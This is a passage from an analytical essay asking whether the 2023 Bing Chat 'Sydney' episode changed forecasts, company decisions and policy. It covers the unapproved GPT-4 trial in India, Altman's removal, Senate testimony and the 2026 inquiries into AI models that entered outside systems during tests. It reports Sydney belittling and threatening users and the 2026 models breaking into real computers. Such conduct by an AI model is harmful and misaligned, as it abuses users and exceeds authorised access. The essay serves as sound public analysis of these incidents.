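On 24 March, five weeks after Ratios called Bing chat the AI fire alarm, Leong (2023) suggested in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the forecasts themselves might be the fire alarm. One reader responded by predicting an AI bubble and no AGI within ten years.

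The forecast of January 2026 for weak AGI turned out to be too early, and by that April the Metaculus estimate was April 2028. This may be partly because one system has to pass every test, and a model can be excellent at mathematics without anyone having shown that it can finish an old video game.

### People who said Bing changed their minds

Unlike these polls, personal testimony can identify a cause, but only for the people who choose to speak. In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter said the Bing fiasco had pushed them to look deeper into AI safety, though they thought they would probably have done so eventually without it.

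In a comment on *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a reader thanked Ratios for covering incidents they had missed, and said they had been growing more concerned by the day since the beginning of the year, more than a month before Bing Chat launched. Another commenter's main lesson was that humanity would not pass up any reasonable chance of doom until something bad enough happened, which Bing had made more vivid to them.

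These people were already reading forums about AI risk, so their reactions are weak evidence of how outsiders reacted. Roose is a more interesting case because he was a technology columnist with a large general audience. A year after the conversation, he wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the complaint he heard most often about chatbots was that they were too boring. By October 2026 he had written *The AGI Chronicles*, a book on the race to build superintelligence. The headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that "we are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths". He clearly takes the danger seriously, but a technology journalist had many other reasons to write such a book by 2026, so it is hard to know how much of his concern goes back to Sydney.

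Many users reacted in the opposite way. When Microsoft shortened conversations, some fans demanded Sydney back. One person on the EA Forum found its outbursts rather cute, like a small child's tantrum, and worried that people would later dismiss misaligned AI as something Microsoft had already shut down.

On 7 March, OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023) reported that several million people were on the waiting list and that Reddit's Bing forum ranked in the top 5% of the site's communities. A cybersecurity specialist there said they had not used Google since getting access. Bad press had eased after the limits, while interest kept growing. If Bing was a fire alarm, a great many people responded by signing up to use it. That doesn't prove they were unafraid, since someone can find a chatbot disturbing and still want to try it.

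### How the thread's predictions turned out

The predictions about Bing itself soon proved wrong. The layman was sure that Microsoft would take the chatbot down within 24 hours of the von Hagen incident, and was baffled when it didn't. Another commenter guessed that Bing would lose its internet connection over some trivial offence before it could do anything catastrophic. Microsoft let the chatbot keep searching the web but limited the length of conversations, then began to relax those limits within a week.

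Ratios was wrong that the world would be on the verge of superintelligence within a year, as the critic had suspected. By February 2024, Roose was hearing that chatbots were boring.

The critic gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two to three years, or by February 2026 at the latest. The critic defined AGI unusually strictly, as arriving at the point where "we're either dead or we've won", and by that standard it did not arrive in time. This counts slightly in the forecast's favor, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 10% was a better estimate than 2% or 20%. The critic also gave a 50% chance within ten to fifteen years, or by 2033 to 2038, and a 90% chance by 2050, and it is too early to judge either.

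The layman's guess of five years is also open until February 2028, and it looks much less wild than it did. The layman had admitted that their earlier date of 2050 rested mainly on "utter whimsy". Metaculus gave a date of April 2028 for weak AGI, only two months after the five years run out, although weak AGI is a much lower bar than the critic's AGI.

The commenters' doubts about whether language models could do science have held up worst. One commenter argued that writing a poem about sunshine and butterflies was vastly easier than producing a theory of everything, and suspected that language models would stall before producing new scientific knowledge. The newcomer who was 99% sure that chatbots could never be dangerous agreed that even a model close to human level in conversation might be far from a scientific breakthrough. Another commenter saw no fundamental barrier between the creativity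 ChatGPT already had and writing papers in mathematics and machine learning.

Later results supported that last commenter's view. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues had a language model write many small programs, scored them automatically and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. The method beat the best solutions then known for one version of the cap set problem, a long-studied question about how many points can be chosen with no three in a line. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

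The doubters can fairly point out that neither result came from text prediction alone. The first relied on a separate program to score the model's attempts, and developers had used reinforcement learning to train the olympiad models to work through hard problems. One doubter had suggested that real intelligence might need something beyond next-word prediction and huge computing power, and these results don't settle that question. The newcomer's broader claim that no later version of ChatGPT could ever act as an agent was wrong, since language models now routinely act as agents.

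## What companies and governments did

Ratios hoped that the alarm would spread to more respectable people, a group that includes those who run companies and write laws. Their decisions are better evidence of an alarm's effects than polls and forecasts, which can't show whether anybody acted.

Three tests seem reasonable for judging whether Sydney changed a decision. The person who made the decision should have cited Bing Chat or Sydney as a reason. The decision should have come after the episode, which rules out plans that were already under way. And there should be some reason to think the person would otherwise have decided differently. These tests are strict and will miss any influence that nobody admitted or noticed, but without them one could credit Sydney with almost any AI policy made after February 2023.

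### Microsoft kept Bing Chat running

Microsoft's limits on conversation length easily pass all three tests, since the company imposed them in response to the chatbot's behavior and had no other obvious reason to restrict its testers.

Withdrawing the chatbot would have been a stronger reaction, and Microsoft had withdrawn one before. In 2016 it released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it offline less than 24 hours later, after Tay began using racial slurs. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) describes that case and a more recent one, in which Meta took down a model trained on scientific papers after it invented a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Kevin Scott said in February 2023 that Tay had convinced Microsoft it had to solve such problems before trying again.

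Microsoft probably treated Bing Chat differently from Tay because much more money was at stake. Tay was an experiment, while Bing Chat was the company's challenge to Google's search business. The harm was also easier to tolerate because Bing insulted people one at a time, often after they had provoked it, while Tay posted its slurs in public.

Microsoft executives defended testing the chatbot on the public. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this remark. Scott told Roose that conversations like his would be impossible to discover in the lab. Microsoft had received at least one complaint before the launch, which weakens this defence.

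Other companies did not slow down either. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than a month after Roose's article, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. Digital Trends mentions reports that Microsoft employees often brought up the name Sydney to make fun of Bing's early days.

### The trials in India

Microsoft began trials of the earlier Sydney chatbot in India in late 2020, using older models. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user there complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum.

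According to the user, the chatbot became rude after being compared to a robot named Sophia. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) describes it as obsessed with an imaginary battle between Sophia and its creator. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". It called a plan to share screenshots futile. According to Bloomberg (2023), when asked how to give feedback, it answered that it did not learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

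A second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied in the thread did not seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether the post was about a Bing issue.

Hardly anyone outside the forum noticed the thread until 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping company Nomic, pointed it out on the social network Mastodon. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. They probably were, because the user posted them three months before Sydney became famous, too early to imitate the February transcripts, and they have the same short, repetitive, indignant sentences.

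It is harder to establish what Microsoft knew. On 19 February, the day before Schmidt's post, Mikhail Parakhin of the Bing team tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. But Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies going back to November. The two accounts can't both be entirely right. In the statement Bloomberg quotes, Microsoft said only that insights from the earlier trials had informed the new Bing and that tuning continued. It did not confirm that anyone had read this complaint and acted on it. Parakhin's account fits better with the baffled reply on the forum.

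If so, Microsoft's failure was fairly ordinary. Its trial exposed the problem, but the report never reached the people who could have fixed it. This weakens Scott's claim about what a lab can discover, since a small trial had turned up the same behavior. It also means the first person to raise an alarm about Sydney got no useful response.

### OpenAI's board

The trials in India also caused trouble at OpenAI, because in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 there through Bing before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had approved it. The board's job was to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Microsoft at first denied testing the model before approval, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions, according to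 a letter that Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of the US Congress, sent to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

GPT-4 may have written the insults of November 2022, since the dates and the style fit, but this is a guess. Microsoft said that the Indian chatbot ran on "earlier models", and the forum thread does not identify which version the user had used.

OpenAI's board, which could dismiss Altman, learned of the unapproved trial by chance. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal told the story in March 2025, in an extract from a book about Altman. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises the extract, in which an employee told a director about the trial after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. In the New Yorker's April 2026 account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the employee pulled the director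 Tasha McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

Accounts differ on how responsible OpenAI was for this. thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the trial. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, cites the New Yorker's investigation in reporting that OpenAI had advised against the trial and Microsoft went ahead anyway. In either account, the safety board had not approved it and Altman did not tell the directors.

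The directors removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) calls the Indian trial a pivotal moment in their loss of trust. That is probably too strong, because Hagey's account lists many other grievances. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. In thezvi's view, Hagey's most serious allegation is that Altman falsely told the director Ilya Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

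The former directors' statements also suggest that they lost trust in Altman gradually, with India as one of several causes. Toner complained that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026, she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that directors were routinely uninformed about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the removal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

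The directors objected that Microsoft had skipped a review and that Altman had not told them. These complaints were not about what Sydney said, and the directors could have made them just as strongly about a well-behaved chatbot. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the same trial that the model tested in India did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for when the technology became more powerful.

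The unapproved trial therefore meets two of the three tests for having influenced Altman's removal, because it came first and people close to the decision cite it. It is doubtful whether it meets the third, since the directors had enough other reasons to act. Those people do not cite the hostile persona. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

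thezvi gives another reason to take the Indian trial seriously, which is that its results entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. Later models did learn about Sydney from text, as Llama 3.1's rant about Roose suggests. But the Indian trial left behind a few forum posts that almost nobody had read, while the February launch produced thousands of articles and screenshots. If Sydney has become a lasting part of the training data, the public release is much more likely to be responsible.

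In an August 2024 letter, Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews since Microsoft's admission, what would allow a product to bypass them, and who could veto a release. This is the clearest case of politicians citing something that happened during Bing Chat's development. But the letter was mainly about whistleblower protection and Altman's conflicts of interest, and they would very probably have written it without this example.

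### Campaigners and lawmakers

Some people used Sydney straight away to argue for action. Connor Leahy, who was already running the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME in February 2023 that Bing Chat was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". Given his work, Sydney gave him an example and an audience for a concern he already had. The same is probably true of most advocates who cited it.

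On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known campaign of that spring. The open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control, which was close to Karnofsky's worry about Bing. But the letter did not mention Bing or Sydney, and the pause it proposed would have left Bing Chat running. GPT-4's release eight days earlier is a more obvious prompt. Sydney may have made some people more willing to sign, though the letter contains no evidence of this.

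Sydney came up in the US Senate on 16 May, at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI where Altman was the main witness. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained in his opening statement that OpenAI was largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a battle between search engines that make things up. He later said that in Microsoft's place he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney, and that its failure to do so had been a wake-up call for him.

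By that account, Microsoft's response changed Marcus's view of the companies, although he had distrusted the technology for years. He had written in February about the Indian complaint, which he first took for a hoax because it seemed too embarrassing to be true. The company's behavior worried him, as it had worried Karnofsky, and his worry did not depend on believing that Sydney had intentions of its own.

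On 25 July the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation with Sydney before the same subcommittee while arguing for stronger regulation. His proposals included a right for people to know when they are talking to a machine, recalls of systems that break the rules, and a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Russell had been warning about uncontrolled AI since well before 2023, so he would probably have asked for just as much without Roose's transcript.

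Within months, Marcus and Russell had cited Sydney as an example in testimony to the Senate. Their testimony doesn't show that any senator changed position because of the example, and the hearings produced no statute that year.

The timing of the EU's AI Act is some evidence against Sydney having influenced it. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and in December 2022, before Bing Chat launched, national governments agreed on a version that covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many different uses. The European Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, adding duties for companies that build foundation models, the large models on which products like chatbots run. The adopted amendments mention neither Bing nor Sydney, and the Parliament's press service used ChatGPT as its example of generative AI. Legislators rarely name products in a law, so the omission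 is weak evidence on its own. But they were already considering rules for general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT had come out before Bing Chat and had far more users.

### The response in 2026

Officials reacted very differently in 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. That October, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

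Greater legal powers explain part of the difference in Europe. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers under the AI Act, as The Next Web reported that month. It had no such powers in February 2023, but Italy's data protection authority was able to use existing privacy rules to block ChatGPT at the end of March 2023.

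This explanation hardly works for the United States. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, published by Axios in October 2026, the agency was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. It had that power when Sydney appeared, and used it to investigate OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statements about real people and a leak of users' data, as the Washington Post reported in July 2023. So regulators in 2023 were willing to act on AI, but only on familiar harms such as defamation and lost data, which didn't easily cover a chatbot declaring its love to a columnist.

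Actual harm therefore seems to be the better explanation. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, whereas in 2026 a model had entered the systems of outside organisations. A regulator could ask what had happened, to whom, and which safeguard had failed, without first deciding whether the model had intended anything. The newer incidents were also closer to what most people mean by a warning shot.

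More capable models are part of the same explanation, because they can carry out a threat instead of only making it. Greater capability also changes how officials can reasonably interpret an accident. When Bing misbehaved, someone could agree that Microsoft had been careless and still think the worst outcome was an upset customer. The same carelessness is much more serious with a model that can break into computers.

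Earlier warnings may also have helped, though their influence is the hardest to trace. Russell had told senators three years before that a model breaking into other computers should trigger a shutdown, so at least some of them had already heard that no system should be allowed to do this. But his warning would have applied to the 2026 incidents whether or not he had also mentioned Sydney, and the reported inquiries concern recent security failures rather than events in 2023.

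Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers the 2026 tests, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Microsoft could not have used that defence for Bing Chat, because it had released the chatbot as a product. In that respect, Bing Chat would be the easier case for a European regulator today.
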